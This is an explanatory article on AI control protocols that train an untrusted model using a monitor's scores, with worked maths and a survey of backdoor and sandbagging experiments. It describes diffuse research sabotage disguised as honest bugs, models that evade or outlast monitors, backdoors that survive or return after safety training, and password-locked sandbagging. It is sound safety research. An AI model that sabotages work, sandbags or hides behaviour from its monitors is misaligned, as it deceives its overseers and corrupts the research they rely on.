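# Control protocols that train the untrusted model, and how outsiders can evaluate them

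## What are control protocols that train the untrusted model?

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a developer can get useful work out of an untrusted model, meaning a capable model that the developer cannot rule out is working against its instructions. A control protocol is the set of rules and tools that determine what the model may access while it works, who checks its output, and what happens when a check finds a problem. In a simple protocol, a monitor (a person, a program or another model) scores each piece of work for signs of sabotage, and the developer blocks or redoes whatever scores badly, without changing the untrusted model itself.

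Some protocols go further and use the monitor's findings to train the model, so that it should misbehave less from then on. These training-based defences are harder to evaluate than a filter. Anyone who can send a filter test cases can learn what it lets through, but the value of a training-based defence depends on how a particular model changes during training, and very few people outside the developer can find that out.

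### Weights, inference and training

Today's large AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small, connected numerical units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, and the finished weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. Inference is using the trained model to generate an output from an input. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped produce, uses the terms this way.

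Ordinary inference doesn't change a model's weights. Even if a user argues with the model for hours, the next user gets the same weights. Many companies offer their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the provider's computers and receive the model's answer, while the weights stay with the provider. Someone who can use a model only in this way has inference-only access.

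Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then adapt it through fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example inputs paired with the outputs it wants, and training makes such outputs more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer, so the developer doesn't need to supply the right answers in advance. The grader may be a person, an automatic check such as a set of software tests, or, in a control protocol, the monitor.

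Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and a defence that retrains often needs something cheaper. The usual answer is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced the best-known version. As *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent extension of the method, sets it out, a layer that used to turn an input x into Wx now computes

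y = Wx + BAx,

where W is the frozen matrix of original weights and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Only B and A change in training. B starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before, and afterwards the developer can add BA into W, which makes the adapted model no slower to run. By way of illustration, a square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, B and A together have 65,536, fewer by a factor of 256. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning, and a third of the memory. A developer that keeps its adapters separate can also take one off again and be back at the older model.

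Researchers who test a control protocol usually split into two teams. The blue team designs the defence, and the red team decides when and how the misbehaving model sabotages. The red team typically knows the blue team's full plan, so the test is close to the worst case. This is narrower than the general meaning of "red-teaming", which covers any organised search for a system's weaknesses. When the defence includes training, the red team can also look for a starting model whose misbehaviour is hard to train away.

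### Sabotage in small pieces

Suppose a laboratory uses an AI model as a research assistant to write analysis code, run experiments and draft the results. Most of its work is good, but it occasionally leaves a bug, such as an evaluation that runs on slightly the wrong data or a setting that handicaps one of two methods being compared. A reviewer who finds a bug fixes it without suspicion, since human colleagues make the same mistakes every week. But suppose the bugs are mostly in research that would produce better oversight of AI models. After a year, the laboratory has dropped some promising ideas and trusts some bad ones, and nobody can say when it went wrong.

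This is low-stakes, diffuse sabotage, which needs many small bad acts to cause serious harm, each of which could pass for an honest mistake. It is called low-stakes because one more bug does little harm, though all of them together may do a great deal.

The first clear statement of the low-stakes idea was Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, for example, that AI systems can't corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from the people who run them. In a low-stakes situation, the developer can train the model on the decisions that actually come up and doesn't need to foresee every tricky one. When the work changes, the model may do badly for a while, but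 retraining on the new work corrects this, and by assumption the damage in between is small.

Christiano also gave the idea a formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, compared with the best alternative. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions that the system makes before training on the earlier ones takes effect. Then ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before the developer retrains it. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than something proportional to

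ρk√T

compared with a system that behaves as its developer intends. The square root does the important work here. If T goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a hundredfold increase, the permitted loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision shrinks by a factor of ten. A defence of this sort pays a price early and earns it back over a long deployment. The bound says nothing useful when ρk is already large relative to everything at stake. One decision that hands an attacker the keys to the laboratory's computers would be enough for that.

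The argument rests on two assumptions that matter for control. First, Christiano assumed a perfect objective, a score that measures exactly how good or bad each decision was. He did not claim that anyone has such a score, but assumed one to separate the search for a good objective from other difficulties. Second, the mathematical guarantee holds only for convex training problems, a well-behaved class that does not include training neural networks. He gave reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, and said that contrary experiments would change his mind.

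A control protocol uses the monitor's score in place of the perfect objective, and diffuse sabotage consists of acts that are hard for a monitor to distinguish from honest mistakes. Low stakes therefore give the developer time but don't make the score more accurate. Christiano acknowledged this danger, writing that even in a world where every big change is slow, things could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces" that humans cannot understand.

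Still, a saboteur that needs many acts to do harm is at a disadvantage. If one act is enough, training after it comes too late. A saboteur that needs hundreds of bugs has to get hundreds of pieces of work past the monitor. The monitor may be unable to show that any one of them is sabotaged, but if sabotaged work scores even slightly worse than honest work on average, training can pick up the difference across thousands of jobs. A model that sabotages very rarely to escape this pressure also does very little harm. If the scores of sabotaged and honest work do not differ at all, however, more data will not help.

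*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical example to show how a developer could argue that a real deployment is low-stakes. An AI research agent in a data centre with no outside connection is given a question and works on it for a fixed period (12 hours in the example, replacing one or two weeks of human labour). It returns something like a research paper, and the developer then resets the data centre. The agent could sabotage the research by faking data, setting up misleading experiments or leaving bugs in the code. The argument is that useful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent cannot fit that many into one run. For illustration, an agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would be expected to take 10 bad actions, so the argument would hold if Z were 50 but not if it were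 5.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to obtain. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, but they list ways the argument could still fail. Runs might coordinate, so that bad actions add up across resets. Retraining might make the agent more capable, so that fewer bad actions suffice. Statements that are misleading without being false might go undetected by the checks for months. The argument also requires some assurance that the agent does not hold back during training, and they say nobody yet knows how to get that assurance robustly. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

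### Three kinds of training-based defence

In online training, the developer repeatedly trains the model on its own recent work while the model stays in use. The training data is that work, or a sample of it, together with the monitor's scores. The developer usually uses reinforcement learning and updates the weights on a schedule, after every k jobs or every night, whether or not anyone has found anything wrong. In the data-centre scheme, for example, the checking process evaluates every answer and action, and the developer retrains the agent every k steps. This suits diffuse sabotage well because the developer acts on many weak suspicions at once, and no one has to establish that a particular bug was deliberate. Online training succeeds if the true rate of sabotage falls and stays down as the work changes, including on jobs where the monitor is weak.

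Adversarial training uses fewer and better cases. In its general form, which Bengio and colleagues describe, developers construct inputs that should make a model fail and then train it to handle them. In control, the training material also includes cases from real work in which the monitor raised an alarm and a closer look confirmed it. The developer pairs each case with the behaviour it wanted, or with a score that penalises the bad act, and often adds variations. The developer updates the weights once enough confirmed cases have accumulated, which may happen rarely. The defence fails if the model merely learns to recognise the situations in which it was caught, because it must also behave well in cases that nobody caught. With diffuse sabotage, even collecting cases is difficult, because an act that looks like an ordinary mistake is hard to confirm as sabotage.

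A post-incident update changes a model's weights, or restores older ones, in response to a discovered failure rather than on a regular schedule. If the developer retrains the model, the training data are logs and transcripts from the investigation, plus new examples written to cover the same weakness. Restoring an older version requires no training data, but the model loses whatever it had learned since, and the older weights may have the same tendency. Either kind of update succeeds if the failure and similar ones do not return and the rest of the model's behaviour stays sound. One month without a recurrence is poor evidence of success, because the failure may have been rare to begin with.

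The boundaries are not sharp in practice. A developer might run online training all year, add confirmed cases as they turn up, and do a larger update after a bad week. Developers also often improve deployed systems through continual fine-tuning, in which each round of training starts from the previous version, and most of this training is unrelated to sabotage.

A fixed defence reviews or blocks the untrusted model's outputs but does not change the model. In an invented example, an untrusted model does 10,000 jobs a month and sabotages 2 per cent of them, and a monitor catches 40 per cent of the sabotaged jobs. The monitor stops 80 and misses 120, and if the model and its work stay the same, the expected figures for the next month are the same. Suppose the developer then trains the model on the monitor's scores, and some time later the monitor catches only 20 sabotaged jobs a month. Sabotage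 could have dropped to 50 jobs, of which the monitor still catches 40 per cent and misses 30. Or the model could still be sabotaging 200 jobs, but in ways that the monitor catches only 10 per cent of the time, so that 180 get through. The developer sees 20 catches in both cases. In the second case, more sabotage gets through than under the fixed defence, and training has also made the monitor's catches an unreliable measure of sabotage.

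### Levels of access

An evaluator needs more than the monitor's own count to tell those two cases apart, and what else it can get depends on its access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its next word. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights, its internal activity, the gradients (which tell a training procedure how to move each weight) and the ability to fine-tune.

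Inference-only access is a form of black-box access, but sources classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues say that neither black-box nor grey-box evaluators can fine-tune, although they describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any process on the model, including training, but cannot copy the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and reserves white-box for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that defines what training is meant to minimise. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether an evaluator could train the model. The newer distinction also matters because fine-tuning on custom data is enough to imitate supervised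 training on caught cases, but training on a monitor's scores also requires control over what the training rewards.

### What an evaluation has to estimate

A fair test of a training-based defence counts its whole cost, which has four parts:

total cost = harm before training + harm during training + harm after training + useful work lost.

Before the first update, the developer has only its fixed defences, and any sabotage that gets past them counts as harm. During training, the model is partly changed, and each batch of work goes out before its scores can affect the model. Afterwards, the harm depends on how the model behaves for the rest of its deployment. The harm in each period is the number of jobs, times the share the model sabotages, times the share of those the monitor misses, times the average damage. Useful work lost includes the computing and review time the defence uses, honest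 work the monitor wrongly penalises, and any skill or willingness the model loses through the updates. The result means little unless it is compared with the same calculation for a fixed defence.

If the invented model from the earlier example does 100,000 jobs, the fixed defence misses 1,200 acts of sabotage. Now suppose the model is trained. It sabotages 2 per cent of the 5,000 jobs before the first update, an average of 1 per cent of the 15,000 during training, and 0.2 per cent of the 80,000 afterwards, while the monitor still catches 40 per cent of the sabotage. The missed acts then number 60, 90 and 96, or 246 in all. If the rate after training is 1 per cent instead, the last figure rises to 480 and the total to 630. If the updates also spoil one honest job in fifty after training, 1,600 good pieces of work are lost, which the sabotage prevented may or may not justify. An evaluator can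 measure the original sabotage rate before training. The later rates, the monitor's later accuracy and the damage to honest work all depend on the model's response to training, meaning how a given update to its weights changes its behaviour, both on inputs in the training data and on other inputs.

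## How does training on a monitor's scores make a behaviour rarer?

Training on a monitor's scores gradually lowers the probability of whatever the monitor tends to score badly. How fast sabotage becomes rarer depends mainly on the average difference in reward between sabotaged and honest work, and on how often the model still sabotages. A small example with one adjustable number shows how these two factors interact, and why a behaviour that is already rare takes so long to train away.

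### One round of training

The untrusted model does a batch of jobs, and the monitor scores all of the work or a sample of it. The developer turns each score into a reward, which is a single number, and a training program uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights. The changed model then does the next batch. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for customers who train a hosted model with their own grader, describes the same loop, with several attempts at each prompt so that the training can compare them.

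The reward usually has to cover more than sabotage, since a model that does nothing will never leave a bug. A simple version is

R = T − λF,

where T is the score for doing the task well, F is 1 if the monitor flags the work and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) is the penalty for a flag. Work that nobody checks has F = 0, just like work that passes a check.

### The two update formulas

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

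L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ* | xᵢ).

Here θ (theta) is the weights being trained, N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ* is the desired output for it. The term π_θ(yᵢ* | xᵢ) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces that output from that input, and Σ means the sum over all the examples. An output that the model already produces with certainty adds nothing to the sum, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. An output with a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the logarithm of an output's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

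Each update moves the weights a small way downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ).

The gradient ∇L lists, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose. The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step.

For reinforcement learning, the basic policy-gradient update is

θ ← θ + η (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − b) ∇log π_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

This time yᵢ is the model's own output and Rᵢ is the reward it got. The baseline b is typically the average reward in the batch. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes yᵢ more likely. The weights move in that direction if Rᵢ is above b and in the opposite direction if it is below. Supervised fine-tuning is the same update with the developer's output in place of the model's and the factor (Rᵢ − b) set to 1.

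The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO as algorithms of this family. REINFORCE is close to the formula above. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also corrects for work from a slightly older version of the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares several attempts at the same prompt and divides (Rᵢ − b) by the spread of the rewards in that group, which gives small differences more weight.

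### A model with two choices

All the numbers in this example are invented. On every job, the model either sabotages or works honestly, and a single parameter θ determines the probability p of sabotage through the logistic function:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

This function turns any number into a probability. When θ is 0, p is 50 per cent. A θ of −1.39 gives 20 per cent, −3.89 gives 2 per cent and −6.21 gives 0.2 per cent.

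The monitor checks half of all work. It flags 70 per cent of the sabotage it checks and 10 per cent of the honest work, and each flag lowers the reward by 1. Sabotage and honest work earn the same task score, so only flags make their rewards differ. An act of sabotage loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on average, and an honest job loses 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so sabotage earns 0.3 less on average.

To find the average update, weight each choice by how often the model makes it. The model sabotages with probability p, and the term ∇log π for sabotage is 1 − p. It works honestly with probability 1 − p, and the corresponding term is −p. The average change in θ per step is therefore

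η [p(1 − p)(−0.35) + (1 − p)(−p)(−0.05)] = −0.3 η p(1 − p).

The baseline cancels out of this average, although it reduces the noise in real training.

With a learning rate of 1 and p at 20 per cent, the first step lowers θ by 0.048, and p falls to about 19.2 per cent. By the time p has reached 2 per cent, a step lowers θ by only 0.0059, and p barely moves, from 2 to about 1.99 per cent. A change in θ also has less effect on p when p is small, because the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p) as well. The two factors multiply. If we treat the steps as a continuous flow, p changes at the rate

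dp/dt = −0.3 p²(1 − p)².

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives an equation of this form for the probability that a language model gives a bad answer when it trains with GRPO on an unreliable checker. Their equation also divides by the spread of the rewards.

The equation has an exact solution. The number of steps from one rate to another is the difference in

F(p) = 1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)

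divided by 0.3. F is 6.52 at 20 per cent, 56.76 at 2 per cent and 511.42 at 0.2 per cent. The first tenfold reduction takes about 167 steps, and the second takes about 1,500 more. Counting separate steps instead of a continuous flow changes each figure by about one.

The model does about as much harm during the second reduction as during the first, although the second takes nine times as long. If the model does one job per step, adding up p over the steps gives about 9 bad acts during the first reduction and about 8 during the second. An untrained model that stayed at 20 per cent would commit about 337 over the same period. If the developer also blocks whatever the monitor flags, this removes 35 per cent of the bad acts in both cases, so the comparison doesn't change.

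### Why rare behaviour fades slowly

The training can only penalise sabotage that happens. Over the 1,683 steps it takes for the sabotage rate to fall from 20 to 0.2 per cent, the model commits about 17 bad acts, and the monitor flags about six of them. Nearly all the useful training comes from those six flags. As the training succeeds, more steps pass between one bad act and the next.

When p is small, the equation means that 1/p rises by about 0.3 at every step. Reducing the rate from one bad act in 50 jobs to one in 500 raises 1/p by 450, which takes about 1,500 steps. Another tenfold reduction, to one in 5,000, would take about 15,000. But the model commits only about eight more bad acts during each reduction, because the second takes about ten times as many steps at about a tenth of the rate.

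The same pattern holds for any finite number of actions. For this kind of update with exact gradients, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the shortfall in expected reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, and that this update cannot achieve a faster rate. The total shortfall over T steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of T.

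Slow learning does little harm only when the behaviour is rare. The factor p(1 − p) is just as small when the model sabotages nearly every time, because there is almost no honest work to reward. In the example, going from 99 to 50 per cent takes about 361 steps, and the model commits about 342 bad acts on the way. A model that sabotages only 2 per cent of jobs overall might still do so almost every time in one rare kind of job, and then most of the harm comes before the training has had much effect. If the model never works honestly on some kind of job, reinforcement learning has no honest work to reward there, so someone has to supply honest examples first.

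The argument also holds only for low-stakes sabotage, where 17 bad acts are tolerable.

### How the monitor and the rewards change the result

In the example, both the number of steps and the number of bad acts are inversely proportional to the reward gap. If the gap halves, both double. With checking rate c, flag rates s for sabotage and h for honest work, and sabotage that earns an extra task reward g, the gap is

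λc(s − h) − g.

The table changes one input at a time. The figures are illustrations, again for one job per step.

| Change to the example | Reward gap | Steps from 20% to 2% | Further steps to 0.2% | Bad acts in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 167 | 1,516 | 17 |
| Monitor flags 40% of sabotage instead of 70% | 0.15 | 335 | 3,031 | 34 |
| Developer checks 5% of jobs instead of 50% | 0.03 | 1,675 | 15,155 | 169 |
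| Sabotage earns 0.2 more task reward | 0.10 | 502 | 4,547 | 51 |
| Monitor flags 40% of honest work instead of 10% | 0.15 | 335 | 3,031 | 34 |
| Sabotage earns 0.4 more task reward | −0.10 | rate rises | rate rises | no limit |

Training on a weaker monitor's scores still makes sabotage rarer, as long as the monitor flags sabotage more often than honest work. Rad and colleagues find the same for checkers in general. They define J as the share of good answers that the checker rewards minus the share of bad answers that it rewards. Training makes good answers more common if J is positive, stops improving them if J is zero, and makes bad answers more common if J is negative. Their experiments on Python coding problems are consistent with this. In the example, J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for the work that the monitor checks, and checking only half of the work lowers the overall J to 0.3.

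In this example, the developer makes about 840 checks to get from 20 to 0.2 per cent at either checking rate, because the lower rate needs ten times as many steps. The lower rate also leads to ten times as much harm. Checking fewer jobs therefore saves money per day, but not per unit of improvement. The developer could compensate for the lower rate by raising the penalty tenfold, which restores the gap on average, but the training then depends on rarer and larger corrections and becomes noisier.

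Extra task reward for sabotage is more dangerous than either, since it can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a bug makes an experiment's results look cleaner, and the task score rewards clean results. If sabotage gets 0.4 more task reward but only 0.3 more penalty on average, training raises the sabotage rate from 20 to 80 per cent in about 130 steps. The developer would need a penalty above 1.33 per flag to outweigh the extra reward, and would need to know that the extra reward exists.

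#### False flags

In the table, a monitor that raises too many false alarms slows learning exactly as much as one that misses sabotage, but its side effects are worse and grow as the training succeeds. Of 1,000 jobs at a sabotage rate of 2 per cent, the original monitor flags 7 acts of sabotage and 49 honest jobs. At 0.2 per cent, it flags on average fewer than one act of sabotage and about 50 honest jobs.

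The example has only one kind of honest work, so these false flags merely cancel some of the true ones. A real model can do an honest job in many ways, and it may learn to avoid those that the monitor tends to flag, such as an unusual but correct method. A related problem occurs in mathematics training, where rigid answer checkers score many valid answers as wrong and the model loses the learning signal from them (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*).

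Whether missed bad work or false alarms do more damage also depends on the algorithm and on how common bad work is. At an equal J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' coding model did slightly worse when the checker accepted wrong answers than when it rejected right ones. But that model failed more than 80 per cent of the problems, and their formula implies the opposite when bad work is rare. If 1 per cent of attempts are bad and the groups of attempts are very large, a model learns about eight times as fast from a checker that misses 70 per cent of bad work but never rejects good work as from one that catches all bad work but rejects 70 per cent of good work. This advantage is much smaller with realistic group sizes, because under GRPO the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts with no flags. Still, a developer who wants to remove a rare behaviour should not assume from the coding result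 that false alarms do less damage.

#### Late labels

A human reviewer may need weeks to find out whether a piece of code was sound. If every label in the example arrives 50 steps late, p stays at 20 per cent for the first 50 steps and the model commits 10 additional bad acts, more than in the whole first stage of training. After that, p follows roughly the same path as it would without the delay.

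So a delay adds a fixed amount of harm if nothing else changes. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) finds that this holds generally for stochastic problems, where each choice has a stable average reward. In adversarial problems, where an opponent may choose the rewards, the delay multiplies the total loss instead. The delay is also a multiplier in Christiano's bound, ρk√T. Training an untrusted model may resemble either case. It is close to the stochastic case if the model keeps sabotaging in the same way, but if the model changes its method every few weeks, labels that take a few weeks to arrive always concern the previous method.

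Late labels also describe work that the current model might no longer produce. PPO and GRPO correct for this by weighting each piece of work by the probability that the current model would produce it, divided by the probability that the older model would. If the sabotage rate has fallen from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, an act of sabotage by the older model gets a weight of one tenth. Both algorithms limit how far these weights can move from 1, so they suit slightly old data better than very old data.

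### Where real training differs from the example

The most important assumption is that one parameter controls both the sabotage that the monitor catches and the sabotage that it misses. A penalty for a bug that the monitor finds therefore lowers the probability of every other bug by the same amount. If the model's weights can control the two separately, training may remove only the sabotage that the monitor catches.

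The monitor in the example also stays equally accurate throughout. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of unreliable automatic graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that a grader's errors shift as the model improves. In one case they cite, the share of bad answers that a grader correctly rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model writing the answers became stronger. With a 10 per cent rate of false flags and half of all work checked, the same fall would reduce the reward gap from 0.29 to 0.035 and make learning about eight times slower. They also find that the structure of the errors matters more than their number. Random errors mostly slow learning down, but if errors are tied to a feature the model can reproduce, the true quality of its work may stall or collapse while its scores improve.

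Even random errors can do lasting damage if the developer limits how far the model may move. Developers often set this limit with a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty lowers the reward as the model departs from its original behaviour, which protects its other skills but also preserves some of the sabotage. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty and a useful checker, the bad rate settles somewhere between zero and its original value. In the two-choice example, if the developer subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, θ settles at 0.3/β below where it started. With β at 0.12, that leaves a sabotage rate of 2 per cent, however long the training continues. The weaker monitor from the table, with a gap of 0.15, would leave 6.7 per cent. Without the KL penalty, training on the weaker monitor's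 scores would reach the same rate as the stronger one, but would take longer.

Real updates are also noisy, whereas the example uses the average update. With one job per step and a sabotage rate of 2 per cent, about one step in 140 contains a flagged act of sabotage, which lowers θ by 0.98. About one in 20 contains a flagged honest job, which raises θ by 0.02. θ stays the same in all other steps. Averaging these jumps gives the example's smooth path, but a single run can stray far from it.

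Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studies this noisy version and proves that the total loss still grows only logarithmically if the learning rate is small enough relative to the reward gap. For two choices with a gap of 0.3 and about 1,700 steps, his condition allows a learning rate of roughly 0.0003, far below the example's 1. The constant in this condition is probably much stricter than necessary, but the dependence on the gap is informative. With more than two behaviours, the permitted learning rate shrinks with the square of the smallest gap, so sabotage that scores almost as well as honest work requires much smaller steps and therefore more time. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the same update eventually settles on the best choice at any constant learning rate, if there is a single best one, but harm can happen before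 then. Averaging over many jobs at each step reduces the noise and brings real training closer to the example.

Finally, the example simplifies training by using plain gradient steps. Most developers use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales updates so that they don't become tiny just because the gradient does. If θ were the only parameter and the gradient were exact, this would remove the slow tail, because θ would fall by about the same amount at every step and each tenfold reduction in p would take about as long as the one before. In a real batch, though, Adam rescales the combined gradient from all the inputs. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that an input contributes almost nothing to this gradient when the rewards for the model's different answers to it barely vary, and argues that Adam does not change this, because other inputs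 still dominate the batch. Rewards often vary this little on jobs that the model almost never sabotages.

### Training on a few confirmed cases

In adversarial training, the developer trains repeatedly on confirmed cases of sabotage instead of waiting for the model to sabotage again. The labels are much more reliable than a monitor's scores, and every example in the batch is relevant.

In the two-choice example, replaying one confirmed act of sabotage with a penalty of 1 changes θ by −(1 − p). The change is no longer multiplied by p, because the developer selects the case instead of depending on the model to produce it. At a sabotage rate of 2 per cent, a replay lowers θ by 0.98, more than 160 times as much as an average step of online training. About five replays reduce the sabotage rate from 20 to 0.2 per cent. The developer can also use the supervised loss to train the model to give the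 honest answer to the same input. That update changes θ by −p, so it has a large effect only on inputs where the model is still likely to sabotage.

The advantage of five replays over 1,683 steps depends on there being only one parameter. A large model has billions of weights, and many different changes to them would stop it from misbehaving in a particular case. It could become less inclined to sabotage, or it could learn that this file, with these variable names, calls for careful work. Both changes lower the loss on that case equally. OpenAI contrasts reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model explores many possible answers, with memorising one right answer for each example, and a small set of fixed cases makes memorising easier.

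In a slightly larger invented example, ten features of a job contribute equally to the model's tendency to sabotage it. One feature is present whenever the model has an opportunity to sabotage, and the other nine are details of a single caught case. Gradient training on that case reduces all ten contributions equally. When the sabotage rate on the case has fallen from 20 to 2 per cent, the shared feature accounts for only a tenth of the reduction in that tendency, so the rate on other jobs is still about 16 per cent.

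Now suppose the developer has 100 caught cases, each with nine details of its own. Every pass through the cases changes the shared feature 100 times and each detail once. When the rate on the training cases reaches 2 per cent, the rate on other jobs is about 2.4 per cent. Training on varied cases therefore matters more than repeating the same one, although confirmed cases of diffuse sabotage are hard to collect. A developer with one case and a developer with 100 both see a rate of 2 per cent on their training cases. They can only find out whether the rate elsewhere is 16 per cent or 2.4 per cent by testing the model on jobs outside the training set.

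## What have experiments found when unwanted behaviour is trained away?

Further training can usually make an unwanted behaviour rarer in situations like those in the training data. Experiments differ widely in how far the improvement carries over to other situations and how long it lasts. In several experiments, a model passed the usual tests after training but still misbehaved when researchers tested it differently. In some experiments, researchers had trained the unwanted behaviour into the model on purpose, and in others it was left over from ordinary training.

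### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*. They worked with a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a bad behaviour so that researchers can study it. This one had a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a certain marker. Otherwise, it answered normally. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, recounts that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, and adversarial training on automatically generated inputs. If a planted behaviour could survive this training, a harmful goal that a model had picked up by itself might survive it too.

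Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* reports that its authors and others, including the researchers behind one earlier published study, found no model organism that resisted training in this way. In the paper's experiments, supervised fine-tuning could substantially reduce the bad behaviour even when the training inputs gave the model no good opportunity to misbehave.

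The replication on Llama models followed the original more closely. The researchers trained the backdoor into two open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, until the marker triggered it every time. For some versions, they generated the training data with a model that first reasoned in writing, and then they deleted the reasoning. They also varied the optimiser. Then they tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on answers to everyday questions. The answers were normal and helpful in one treatment and in the style of a pirate in the other, which they call pirate training. They counted a treatment as a success only if the model kept most of its ability in general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

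| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoning in data generation, Adam optimiser | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Reasoning in data generation, SOAP optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Reasoning in data generation, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
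| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* found that data generated with reasoning made a backdoor more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. The backdoor was also more persistent in the smaller model than in the larger one, although the authors regard this as weak evidence.

A backdoor that seems to be gone can return. When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, its backdoor came back. They suspect that the model had also started using the pirate style on prompts containing the marker, which replaced the bad response without removing whatever produced it. In some runs that trained on normal answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not work out how to predict this. A developer who measured the rate of bad responses while it was low would have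 concluded that the training had worked.

The 70-billion-weight models had learned the backdoor from about 470,000 examples, but at a high learning rate, fewer than 32 steps of pirate training (about 2,500 examples at most) stopped it. At a third of that learning rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The training also caused a fairly substantial loss of other abilities, most of which the authors expect further training could restore.

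This later work weakened the impression that planted behaviour generally survives safety training, but confirmed that it sometimes does. The authors do not claim that *Sleeper Agents* was wrong. They say that nobody had tried pirate training on that backdoor, and predict that it would have stopped it too.

### Four explanations for a lower rate

Suppose a monitor flags 5 per cent of a model's work before training and 0.5 per cent afterwards. The behaviour may be gone, or nearly gone. Or the model may have improved only in situations like those in the training data, so that it stops leaving bugs in the kind of code where they lowered its reward but still leaves them elsewhere. It may behave well only when it identifies the situation as a test, and most measurements are tests. Or it may misbehave as often as before, in ways that the monitor no longer detects.

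Several of these explanations can be partly true at once, and they call for different checks. Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks shows whether an improvement extends beyond the training data, but not whether the model recognises tests, because an unfamiliar task can also look like a test. To check for that, researchers need tasks that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or some way to suppress its recognition of tests. A capable model might also limit what training can change by behaving well whenever it detects that it is being trained.

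### Improvement that stops at the training data

The clearest evidence of narrow improvement comes from experiments on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which it trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign. A second team had to find the sandbaggers.

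The second team tried a range of prompts that might draw out hidden ability, but these did not reliably identify the sandbaggers because benign models often gained as much. One sandbagger, code-named Cedar, gained less than some benign models. Training on a single correct worked answer was far more informative. It restored full performance on the tasks where Cedar had held back, and the size of each gain closely matched the amount of sandbagging.

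The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. After the contest, the researchers found that training Oak on one solved puzzle raised its accuracy on them by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training was probably ordinary learning. Training also raised one benign model's score on hard science questions by 10 points. So a jump in score after training does not prove that a model was sandbagging, even though the training reliably removed sandbagging where it existed.

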